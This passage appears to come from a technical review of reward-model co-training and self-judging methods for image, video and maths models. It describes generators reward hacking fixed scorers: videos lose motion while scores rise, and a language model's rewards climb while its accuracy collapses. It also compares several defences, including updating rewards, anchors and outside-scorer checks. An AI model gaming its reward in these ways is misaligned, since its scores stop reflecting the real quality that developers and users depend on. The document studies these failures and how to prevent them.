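The reward rose while most of the movement disappeared. Subject consistency improved only because a nearly still subject looks the same in every frame.

By step 500, the reward model gave generated clips an average score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for real ones. The generated clips had also become more alike in the features that the reward model uses. In a related analysis, only 1.3% of each clip's nearest neighbours in those features came from the other group, real or generated. As the distribution-shift argument predicts, the generator had apparently moved into a region that the reward model's training data did not cover, where almost everything got a high score.

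The generator in the table's run was already restrained, because it also kept training on real videos with the ordinary velocity loss. Without that loss, its videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Latent rewards may be especially easy to exploit because the scorer takes the generator's output directly, without a decoder in between.

A more accurate fixed reward model delayed the loss of motion but did not prevent it. Su and colleagues built reward models from features at four depths of the generator's network. With the most accurate one, which predicted 76.4% of held-out preferences, motion fell below 30 after 850 updates. With the other three, this took 290 to 510 updates.

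Two of the paper's tables report different scores for this experiment. At step 500, the first gives the fixed-reward generator 54.2 for motion and 67.1 for imaging, while the second gives it 67.1 for motion and 60.0 for imaging. The figures may come from different runs. Both tables show damage, but the first shows it mainly in the motion and the second mainly in the picture.

### Can people label the new outputs?

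Developers can pause training, ask people to compare the latest outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this on a small language model. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, labelled answers to 1,000 instructions.

Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and the large model's scores rose. With most versions of the method, the gains flattened after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the generator from its original version each round was also safer, because a generator that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploits.

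A few rounds like this are practical for short videos, because a thousand pairs of five-second clips take less than three hours to play and several people can share the work. Continuous relabelling isn't feasible, though. CoRe, the co-training method from Su and colleagues, takes about two hours on four data-centre chips and updates the reward model up to ten times before every generator step. The two approaches could be combined, with automatic updates during a round and human labels between rounds.

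Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels altogether by giving old pairs different weights. If π₀ and πₜ are the probabilities that the original and current models assign to an answer, the weight of a pair of answers A and B is:

w = (πₜ(A) / π₀(A)) × (πₜ(B) / π₀(B))

If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write answer A and twice as likely to write answer B, the pair counts six times as much in training the reward model. The reward model therefore learns most from old answers that resemble the current model's. This weighting improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks compared with standard methods.

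Reweighting can correct for an exploit only if the exploit already appears in the labelled pairs. If it is very rare there, a few pairs get very large weights and the result becomes unreliable. Reweighting is also harder to use for images and video than for text, because it requires the probability of each finished output, which takes a lot of computation with diffusion models.

### The training loop and its link to GANs

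Most co-training methods for images and video follow the same loop:

1. Start with a capable generator, a reward model and a set of good reference images or clips.
2. Use the current generator to make outputs for a batch of prompts.
3. Update the reward model so that it scores the references above these outputs.
4. Hold the reward model fixed while updating the generator to raise its scores, for example with GRPO or reward gradients.
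5. Repeat from step 2 with the new generator.

Step 3 needs no annotators because the reference always counts as the better example.

The loop closely resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones, while a generator network learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Diffusion models and other step-by-step generators have largely replaced GANs for high-quality images (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *AdaGen*, 2026), but co-training reuses the discriminator as a reward.

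Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, describe what such a reward measures. It approximates the logarithm of how much more common an output is among the references than among the generator's outputs:

r(x) ≈ log( p_reference(x) / p_generator(x) )

Suppose 10% of the reference clips are nearly still. If 5% of the generated clips are nearly still, such a clip scores log(0.10/0.05), or +0.69. If the generator then makes 60% of its clips nearly still, the score falls to log(0.10/0.60), or −1.79. The reward for an exploit therefore falls as the generator uses it more, which cannot happen with a fixed reward.

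Under this formula, all outputs score zero once the generator produces every kind of output as often as the references contain it, so the generator has nothing more to learn from the reward. A reward that only separates references from generated outputs can therefore make a generator as good as its references, but doesn't train it to surpass them.

GANs are often unstable. Ye and colleagues blame the gradients that pass from the discriminator into the generator, so they give the generator only a score. Adv-GRPO and AdaGen also give the generator only a score. CoRe, however, passes gradients from its reward model to the generator, which may be one reason it needs additional restraints.

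### Adv-GRPO: learning from another generator's images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, developed Adv-GRPO, which adds co-training to Flow-GRPO. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 in groups of 16 images per prompt, and used eight images per prompt from Alibaba's Qwen-Image generator as references.

The first version starts with PickScore as the reward model. It compares two averages during training and updates PickScore only if:

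average score of generated images > average score of references

Mao and colleagues treat this as a warning sign of reward hacking, because they consider the references better images. The update trains PickScore to score references high and generated images low. It changes only the last two layers of the network that processes the image, which should preserve much of what PickScore learned from people.

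A second version uses DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images without human labels. DINOv2 itself stays fixed, and a small head learns to tell references from generated images. The head scores the image as a whole and also a random selection of small patches:

reward = 0.7 × whole-image score + 0.3 × average patch score

The whole-image score covers composition and subject, while the patches show faults in texture and detail. The head receives ten updates for each generator update.

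A third version rewards legible text. The text recognizer is a fixed program, so there is no reward model to update. Mao and colleagues instead combine its score with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference.

The paper's three headline win rates come from different versions, and each measures something different.

| Win rate | What people judged | Reward used | Compared with |
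|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | Image quality | Co-trained PickScore | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore |
| 72.4% | Aesthetics | Co-trained DINO head | Original Stable Diffusion 3 |
| 85.3% | Aesthetics | Text recognition and similarity to references | Flow-GRPO with text recognition |

The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 70.0% as a result for aesthetics. The 85.3% isn't evidence for co-training, because that version has no co-trained reward model. Each comparison used 100 prompts with three expert judgments per prompt, so the 70.0% has a margin of error of 5 to 9 points, depending on how independent the three judgments are.

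The 70.0% is the most direct evidence that updating PickScore helps. The original PickScore rated the two generators almost equally (22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, up from 21.70), yet people preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images. The same judges found that Adv-GRPO's images had better aesthetics but worse quality than the original Stable Diffusion 3's, so updating the reward reduced the damage from PickScore but did not remove it.

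Part of the improvement may come from imitating Qwen-Image. The references strongly influence the result, since the same method taught the generator to draw in an anime style when the references were anime pictures. People preferred the DINO version to a generator trained directly on the references in over 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and quality. This shows that Adv-GRPO makes better use of the references, but it may do so by teaching imitation more effectively than direct training does.

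A fairer test of co-training compares it with a fixed reward that uses the same kind of information. Flow-GRPO, rewarded for DINO similarity to reference images, lost to the co-trained DINO head in 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. The generator therefore seems to benefit from learning how its own images differ from the references, not just from having them. Researchers could test how much of the result depends on Qwen-Image by repeating the experiment with references no better than the original generator's best images.

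### CoRe: good, poor and generated clips

To keep the reward model from learning realness in place of quality, CoRe uses three clips for each prompt: a good one, a poor one and a newly generated one. The good and poor clips come from a collection of preference pairs called VideoDPO, and the paper treats both as real video. All three receive the same amount of noise before scoring. The loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(good) − r(generated)) − 0.5 × log σ(r(good) − r(poor))

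The first part trains the reward model to recognise the current generator's faults. The second part compares two real clips, so the model can't rely on signs of artificial origin and has to judge quality, such as whether the motion is steady. The loss doesn't specify whether a generated clip should score above a poor real one, so a reward model could still use some signs that a clip is real without being penalised.

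The reward model uses features from inside the generator's network, and only a small head on top of them learns from this loss. The head gets ten updates, each on freshly generated clips, before each generator update.

CoRe then gives the generator a relative target, the score of the good real clip for the same prompt:

reward loss = max(0, r(real) − r(generated))

If the real clip scores 1.0 and the generated one 0.4, the loss is 0.6 and training pushes the generated score up. If the generated clip scores 1.6, the difference is −0.6, so the loss is zero and the reward doesn't push the score any further above the real clip's.

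An earlier version used a logistic function to map scores to between 0 and 1 and set a fixed target of 0.9. A raw score of 1.6 maps to 0.83, so training would keep raising it until it reached 2.2. In practice, the reward model gave both real and generated clips about 0.55. The generator never reached the target, so every step pushed it to score higher. With the relative target, the reward loss was zero in 44% of the steps.

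Two other terms still affect the generator when the reward loss is zero. One is the ordinary velocity loss on real videos. The other is a kernel anchor, which pulls the features of each generated clip towards those of the matching good clip.

The table compares the versions on VBench. The versions in the middle three rows start from the same partly trained generator. The kernel anchor row gives a range because Su and colleagues tried two strengths.

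| Version | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor | 81.9–84.7 | 61.2–61.5 | 91.2–91.4 |
| CoRe in the main results | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 |

The relative target stopped the loss of motion, and the kernel anchor added more motion. But CoRe's main result, an average of 84.1 over six VBench measures, doesn't match any run in the paper's list of all runs. The two listed runs with the kernel anchor average 81.0 and 81.4, and the original generator averages 81.4. If the listed runs represent the final method, it made the videos move more without improving the average.

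Imaging quality fell in every version. Even the main result, 64.4, is about the same as the fixed-reward generator's 64.2 after 1,000 steps, which the paper presents as a sign of reward hacking. Su and colleagues suggest that the generator moved towards the look of its training videos, which are only 480p. They also found that the kernel anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the matching clip.

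### Does updating the reward prevent collapse?

Updating the reward did not prevent collapse when Su and colleagues used a fixed target and no kernel anchor. The motion score rose to 89.7 at step 300, then fell to 19.4 by step 750. At a higher learning rate, it fell to 16.7 by step 450. Both runs ended with less motion than the fixed-reward generator had after 1,000 steps. But at step 300 the first run averaged 83.6 over the six measures, almost as high as CoRe's main result, so early stopping would have kept most of the benefit.

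CoRe's stability could therefore come mainly from the relative target and the kernel anchor. Testing both with a fixed reward model would show how much updating the reward model contributes, but the paper doesn't include that test.

The full method also ran only briefly. According to the paper, the generator received 100 updates during warm-up and about 100 afterwards. The generator trained with a fixed reward lost most of its motion between steps 500 and 1,000, so the CoRe run was too short to show whether the method stays stable for that long.

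On the full benchmarks, CoRe raised the VBench score from 84.0 to 84.9 and the VBench-2.0 score from 56.3 to 58.0. The paper reports no human evaluation. Because movement directly raises the VBench score, people might not prefer the new videos despite their higher scores, especially since their imaging quality is lower.

### Separating preference from realness

*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two scoring heads on the same network to keep generated videos realistic. The first learns from preference pairs and then stays fixed, while the second keeps learning to tell real clips from generated ones as the generator trains. The generator, which learns to make videos in one to four steps, is trained to score well on both. A video that exploits flaws in the preference head but doesn't look real should get a lower score from the second head.

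Some preference pairs compare a real clip with a generated one. These pairs are easy, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a reward model can rank them correctly by detecting superficial artifacts, which makes it worse at comparing two similar clips. They therefore limit how much each easy pair can contribute to training. Once the real clip outscores the generated one by more than the average margin in the difficult pairs, the easy pair has no further effect. If that average is 0.8, for example, an easy pair with a margin of 2 no longer affects training.

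However, the preference head cannot learn about new faults. Fixed human preferences capture taste but go out of date. Co-training with references keeps the reward current, though it adds little information about taste, so combining the two seems sensible. The combination still doesn't replace new human judgments of the latest outputs.

### Scores from a changing reward

When the reward model changes, its scores from different times are no longer comparable. A clip that scores 0.7 today might have scored 0.9 yesterday. This does little harm within a single update, because GRPO compares outputs scored by the same version of the reward model, and CoRe compares each generated clip with a real one at the same moment. But over many updates, the reward curve no longer shows whether the generator is improving. Developers need a separate, fixed measure to decide which copy of the generator to keep.

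Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, reduce this drift with an anchor. They train generators that add detail to low-resolution photographs, and they replace the reward model with a stricter version at each stage. An extra loss keeps each version's scores for clean photographs close to those of the original scorer:

anchor loss = |new score − original score|

The clean photographs act as a fixed mark on the scale, so a score of 0.8 means roughly the same at every stage.

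Changing the reward gradually can also make training more stable. Early stages use a simple score for the whole image, and later versions also detect small local faults. On one quality measure, where higher is better, this staged training raised the generator DiT4SR from 71.8 to 73.5, while using the strict reward from the beginning raised it only to 72.0. These reward models learn from a fixed set of 30,000 images with artificial faults, so the experiment shows the benefit of introducing a strict reward gradually but doesn't test learning from the generator's latest outputs.

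### SHIFT and AdaGen

SHIFT, by Ye and colleagues, compares fixed and updated rewards for video more directly. It rewards realistic motion with two discriminators that learn from real and generated clips, without human preference labels. One uses pixel changes between neighbouring frames, and the other uses the paths of points tracked through the whole clip. The generator trains on its own clips, weighted by their relative scores, and on real clips with the ordinary loss.

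The table compares versions of Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator that animates a still image, after the same amount of training. The appearance, motion and overall scores come from VBench. FVD, the video version of FID, measures how far generated videos are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Reward | Appearance | Motion | Overall | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 83.7 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 396 |
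| Neighbouring frames, fixed | 82.5 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 472 |
| Neighbouring frames, updated | 83.1 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 451 |
| Both discriminators, fixed | 82.5 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 460 |
| Both discriminators, updated | 83.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 402 |

Updating the discriminators protected appearance and kept FVD lower, but it did not improve motion. When both discriminators were used, the updated version had a lower VBench motion score than the fixed one and the same overall score. The updates seem mainly to keep the generator close to its original behaviour. The overall gain over the original generator is only 0.4 points.

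AdaGen leaves the generator unchanged. A small network chooses the sampling settings, such as how much noise to remove, for each image at each step. It learns to raise the score from a discriminator that also keeps learning.

Ni and colleagues compared this reward with two fixed ones, FID and ImageReward. Optimising for FID gave a good FID of 2.56, but the images looked poor. Optimising for ImageReward made the images similar in style. The updated discriminator gave a better balance of quality and variety, though the evidence for this comparison is mostly example pictures.

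With the updated discriminator, the image generator DiT-XL improved its FID from 3.31 to 2.19 in 16 sampling steps. Using the discriminator to pick the best of six images (best-of-N sampling) lowered FID further to 1.91. Both FID and the discriminator favour resemblance to real images, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people prefer the results.

### Cooper: when a rule knows the answer

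In mathematics, a program can label the language model's latest answers as correct or incorrect. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels to update a reward model without outside references. At each training step, the program picks one of the language model's answers that matches the known solution. A second language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher.

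The rule suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. It accepted only 63% of all correct answers, often rejecting the others because their format was unusual, but Cooper needs just one correct example per question. The reward model scores the rest, including correct answers that the rule would reject.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for two small language models.

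| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Rule alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the fixed reward model, Qwen's rewards rose nearly to the maximum while its accuracy collapsed, but its accuracy kept improving with Cooper. The accuracy of Cooper's reward model on a separate benchmark also stayed near 89.7% throughout, so frequent updates need not make a reward model worse. However, Cooper beat the rule alone by only half a point, so most of the benefit came from having a reliable rule.

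Cooper's correct examples come from the model in training, so the reward model isn't learning to prefer another model's style. For images, an object counter or text recognition could select correct examples in the same way, but only for prompts that a program can check. For video, developers could make damaged copies of the generator's latest clips, as in IsoVRM's training, and update the reward model on pairs of original and damaged clips.

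## Can one model both generate and judge?

A unified model can make images and answer questions about them, so it can score its own outputs. In three studies, training a generator on its own scores made its outputs match their prompts better. Two of those studies compared this with using a separate judge and found the results about as good. In a fourth study, training a model on its own scores made its images worse until the researchers added some scores from outside the model.

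### Why might a model judge better than it draws?

Checking a picture is often easier than making it. To check that a picture shows "a cat to the left of a dog", a model only has to find the two animals and compare their positions, but to draw the scene it has to get everything in the picture right. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, add that developers tend to put more effort into training a unified model to read images than to make them.

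A model's ability to generate can differ a lot from its ability to judge. Pan and colleagues used two versions of X-Omni, an open unified model. The weaker generator scored 0.21 on GenEval, against 0.68 for the regular version, but did slightly better on a test of image understanding (50.7 against 49.8).

Using the reading side as the judge saves money, because developers don't have to run a second large model or pay for preference labels. The reading side may also be good at interpreting the generator's images, since both sides share training data and parts of the network. But for the same reason, both may have the same gaps in knowledge.

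### SRUM: scoring parts of an image

Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, had BAGEL score regions of its own images and learn more from the good ones:

1. BAGEL reasons about a prompt in writing, then draws an image.
2. A separate segmentation program marks regions of the image, and BAGEL checks which of them matter to the prompt.
3. BAGEL scores each region from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality. It also scores the overall layout, and the researchers rescale that score to between 0 and 1.
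4. The researchers save all the scores, then train the generator on the saved images.

The training uses the ordinary velocity loss, but gives each region its own weight. If R is the region's score and α is the layout score, the two parts of the SRUM loss add up to:

loss = (α·R + 0.5) × (predicted velocity − true velocity)²

For "a microwave hidden by a horse", BAGEL gave the layout 1.0, the horse 0.95 and the floor 0. The horse therefore gets a weight of 1.45 and the floor 0.5. A badly deformed region with a score of −0.9 would get a weight of −0.4, which pushes the generator away from what it drew there.

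On T2I-CompBench, a test of how well images combine objects and attributes, BAGEL's score rose from 82.2 to 86.6. When it wrote out its reasoning before generating the image, its score rose from 84.5 to 88.4. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 82.2 to 88.4, which compares the starting score without written reasoning to the final score with it. BLIP3o, another unified model, improved by only 1.1 points.

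The gains also depend on the test. A general AI judge from the Qwen family graded those results, but on specialised measures BAGEL without written reasoning gained only 1 to 3 points. On GenEval, its average over the six categories rose by less than a point.

When Jin and colleagues replaced BAGEL's own scores with those of a larger external judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the result barely changed, from 88.4 to 88.0. This is a good result for BAGEL, a 7-billion-parameter judge, especially since the grader came from the same family as the external judge, which may have given the external judge an advantage.

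### Scoring by the probability of the prompt

The reward from Pan and colleagues, called GvU, is close to the read-it-back reward described earlier, but the model's own reading side is the judge. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities p that the reading side assigns to the prompt's tokens:

reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L) = exp(average of log p)

The read-it-back reward is the average logarithm itself, so the two formulas would rank a group of images in the same order. Each image gets a single number, which GRPO uses as usual, although the paper calls its reward "token-level".

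The regular X-Omni started with a reward of 0.045, as if it were guessing each token from about 22 equally likely options. Training on 50,000 prompts without images raised its GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.81. On GenEval++, which has more complicated prompts, its reported score rose from 0.282 to 0.404. The category scores after training average 0.43, so one of the figures must be wrong, but either would be a clear improvement.

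The weaker version of X-Omni gained more, from 0.21 to 0.50 on GenEval. Pan and colleagues conclude that self-reward works best when a model understands images much better than it generates them. That is plausible, but a generator that starts at 0.21 also has more room to improve. They did not compare GvU with an external judge.

Self-SpectraReward, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, uses the average logarithm and takes BAGEL's own reading side as the judge. BAGEL improved slightly more on GenEval with this judge than with Qwen3-VL-30B, and by nearly the same amount on TIIF. The researchers repeated the comparison with OmniGen2, another unified model. Its reading side has only 3 billion parameters, but it again did slightly better on average than the 30-billion-parameter judge.

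Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the judge's familiarity with the generator's images. One of their tests suggests that the advantage on GenEval comes more specifically from access to the generator's latent features, which an external judge doesn't have. When BAGEL judges an image, it can use these features as well as ordinary visual ones. Without the latent features, its GenEval result fell from 89.5 to 87.8, slightly below the 88.3 with the external judge.

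| Method | Base model | Test | Before | Own judge | External judge | Judge during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRUM | BAGEL, with written reasoning | T2I-CompBench | 84.5 | 88.4 | 88.0 | Frozen |
| GvU | X-Omni | GenEval | 68 | 81 | – | Apparently changes |
| Self-SpectraReward | BAGEL | GenEval | 84.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 | Frozen |
| Self-SpectraReward | OmniGen2 | Average of four tests | 79.7 | 84.9 | 83.7 | Frozen |

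All these results come from automatic tests, mostly of how well the output matches the prompt. None of the three methods directly rewards beauty, and Jin and colleagues list "a particularly beautiful chair" among the prompts on which SRUM fails.

### Does the judge learn too?

SRUM and Self-SpectraReward only reuse the judge and don't train it jointly with the generator. SRUM saves all its scores before training begins, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe their reward model as frozen.

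GvU is less clear. The paper's formulas use the same parameters for the generator and the judge, so an update to one apparently changes the other. X-Omni's results on reading tests also changed slightly, some for better and some for worse. But the method doesn't train the reading side to judge more accurately, so any change to the judge is a side effect.

Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Solve, Generate*, train one model both to generate and to judge. They add three small sets of trainable weights to a frozen unified model, one each for a Proposer, a Solver and a Generator. The Proposer asks questions about unlabelled photographs, the Solver answers them, and the Generator produces images. The Solver receives a reward for giving the same answer when a question is reworded.

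To score the Generator, the Solver captions a photograph and the Generator draws a new image from the caption. The Solver then answers the same questions about both pictures. The reward is higher when more of the answers match, and it also includes a comparison of captions. After training, BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 82% to 85%.

The weakness is that the Solver's answers can be consistent but wrong. If it answers "five" whenever it is asked how many fingers a hand has, it gets the full reward for consistency. Its answers will also match for a photograph of a hand and a drawing of one with six fingers, so the drawing isn't penalised for the extra finger. The Solver also learns from photographs, not the Generator's latest images, so its training doesn't directly teach it to recognise new exploits.

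*UniCorn* (2026) also trains a unified model to judge images, as well as to turn its own poor images into better ones.

### SPARK: when the answers can be checked

Language models offer a cleaner example of joint training. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B both to solve mathematics problems and to judge solutions. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each with the known solution, and GRPO rewards the correct ones. The model is then trained to judge the same answers by saying whether one is right, picking the better of two, or correcting a wrong one.

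The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests and on two tests of judging with their mathematics sections.

| Training | Mathematics | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Solving only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Solving and judging seem to support each other, since training on both worked better than training on either alone. SPARK's lead in mathematics is partly due to a different test procedure, in which it apparently also checks and revises its answers. The model trained only on solving reached 56.6 when it did the same. The original model's score fell from 49.1 to 39.9 when it checked its own work, because it often misjudged its answers.

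SPARK avoids the main risk of self-reward because a program, not the model's own judgment, decides which answers earn a reward. The program also supplies the correct labels for the judging exercises, so it corrects the model when the model wrongly believes an answer is right. As with Cooper, this works only for outputs that a program can check. Aesthetics can't be checked this way, so a model that learns aesthetics from its own verdicts alone has nothing to correct its mistakes.

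### Do the two sides share blind spots?

If a judge can't distinguish vans from trucks, its scores can't train the generator to distinguish them. If it also scores vans slightly higher, training will make the generator produce vans when prompted for trucks.

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this with Scale-RAE, an open unified model. The reward was how strongly the model answered "yes" when asked whether its own latent matched the prompt. The judge stayed frozen in one version of the experiment and shared the weights being trained in the other. Chen and Pan measured quality with GenEval, DPG-Bench and the average of three outside scorers (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward).

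In all five runs with the frozen judge, the model's own score rose while the outside scores fell. GenEval dropped by 7.6 points. The pictures stayed varied and looked normal, but they followed their prompts less closely. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer. In another, a white truck became a van.

When the generator and judge shared weights, the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points and the judge became less accurate. Before training, Chen and Pan prepared a fixed set of good and bad outputs, which the judge ranked at intervals during training. The chance that it scored a good output above a bad one fell from 81% to 63%, where 50% is guessing. No reward gradient passed through the judge, so it got worse as a side effect of training the generator.

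Freezing the judge prevents this damage, but its scores become less useful as the generator changes. The correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of the outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels for the latest images helped only briefly. Over five rounds, the best correlation after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

These results seem to conflict with the gains from GvU and Self-SpectraReward, but the type of reward may explain the difference. BAGEL's GenEval score also fell slightly when Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as the reward, but it rose when they used the probability of the prompt. A reward that depends on every word of the prompt may be harder to exploit. The base models also differ, so a direct test would train Scale-RAE with both rewards.

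The experiment also doesn't prove that the blind spots are shared. An external judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised Scale-RAE's GenEval score by 6.5 points, but it may be better at reading images. Comparing Scale-RAE's own judge with an equally accurate one from an unrelated model would distinguish between the two explanations.

Studies of other AI judges give some reason to expect that a generator and its judge will share preferences. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models which read images tend to favour their own captions, and that some related models favour each other's. An external judge from the same family as the generator may therefore be less independent than it seems. But these results concern captions, and the bias could be weaker for generated images.

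*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that general AI models were about as good as the smaller reward models at rating images overall, but far worse than people at spotting incorrect anatomy. If a unified model's reading side has the same weakness, rewarding its own images won't fix malformed hands. The main results for SRUM, GvU, Self-SpectraReward and Chen and Pan's experiments include no human ratings, so they can't show whether people would notice such faults.

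### A few outside scores

Chen and Pan's remedy keeps the model's own judge but checks it against the three outside scorers:

1. For the first 250 training steps, the judge changes along with the generator. The researchers then save a frozen copy, which supplies the reward from that point on.
2. The frozen copy scores each latent at several levels of added noise, so an image can't earn a high score by exploiting a flaw at just one level.
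3. The changing judge keeps running as a warning signal. When its scores move far from those of the frozen copy, the outside scorers rate the three images in the group of 12 that it overrates most.
4. The outside scores replace the model's own scores for those three images and help to correct the scores of the rest.

At the main setting, this happens in about a quarter of the steps, so the outside scorers rate only one image in 16. The table shows GenEval scores for Scale-RAE and Show-o2, a stronger unified model.

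| Reward | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 | Seconds per step (Scale-RAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.5 | 73.0 | – |
| Own judge, frozen after 250 steps | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.5 |
| Outside scorers on every image | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on every image | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.4 |
| Own judge, outside scorers on 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.6 |
| Full method, outside scorers on 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.9 |

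The model's own judge made results worse when used alone, but with outside scores for one image in 16, it gave better results than the outside scorers did when they rated every image. This is probably in part because the outside scorers mainly measure general preference, while the model's own judge checks whether the image matches the prompt, which GenEval also tests. The full method also beat the external judge and took less than a third of the time per step.

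### Speech and video

Researchers have studied self-judging less outside images. *Listen, Critique, and Refine* (2026) uses Step-Audio-2-mini, a model that both understands and produces speech. The model speaks a sentence in a requested style, listens to the recording, writes a critique and tries again. Reinforcement learning trains it to make the second attempt better than the first. The paper evaluates the speech with an automatic style score and Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the model itself.

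*UALM* (2025) describes a similar model for general audio, which can also refine its own outputs. Its developers say that the lack of accurate measures of sound quality, musical aesthetics and faithfulness limits further reinforcement learning.

For video, the closest work is *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025), which turns a video generator into a model that scores noisy latents, much as PRISM does. The scorer reuses what the network learned from generating videos, but the paper doesn't test whether a model that can also describe videos judges its own videos well.
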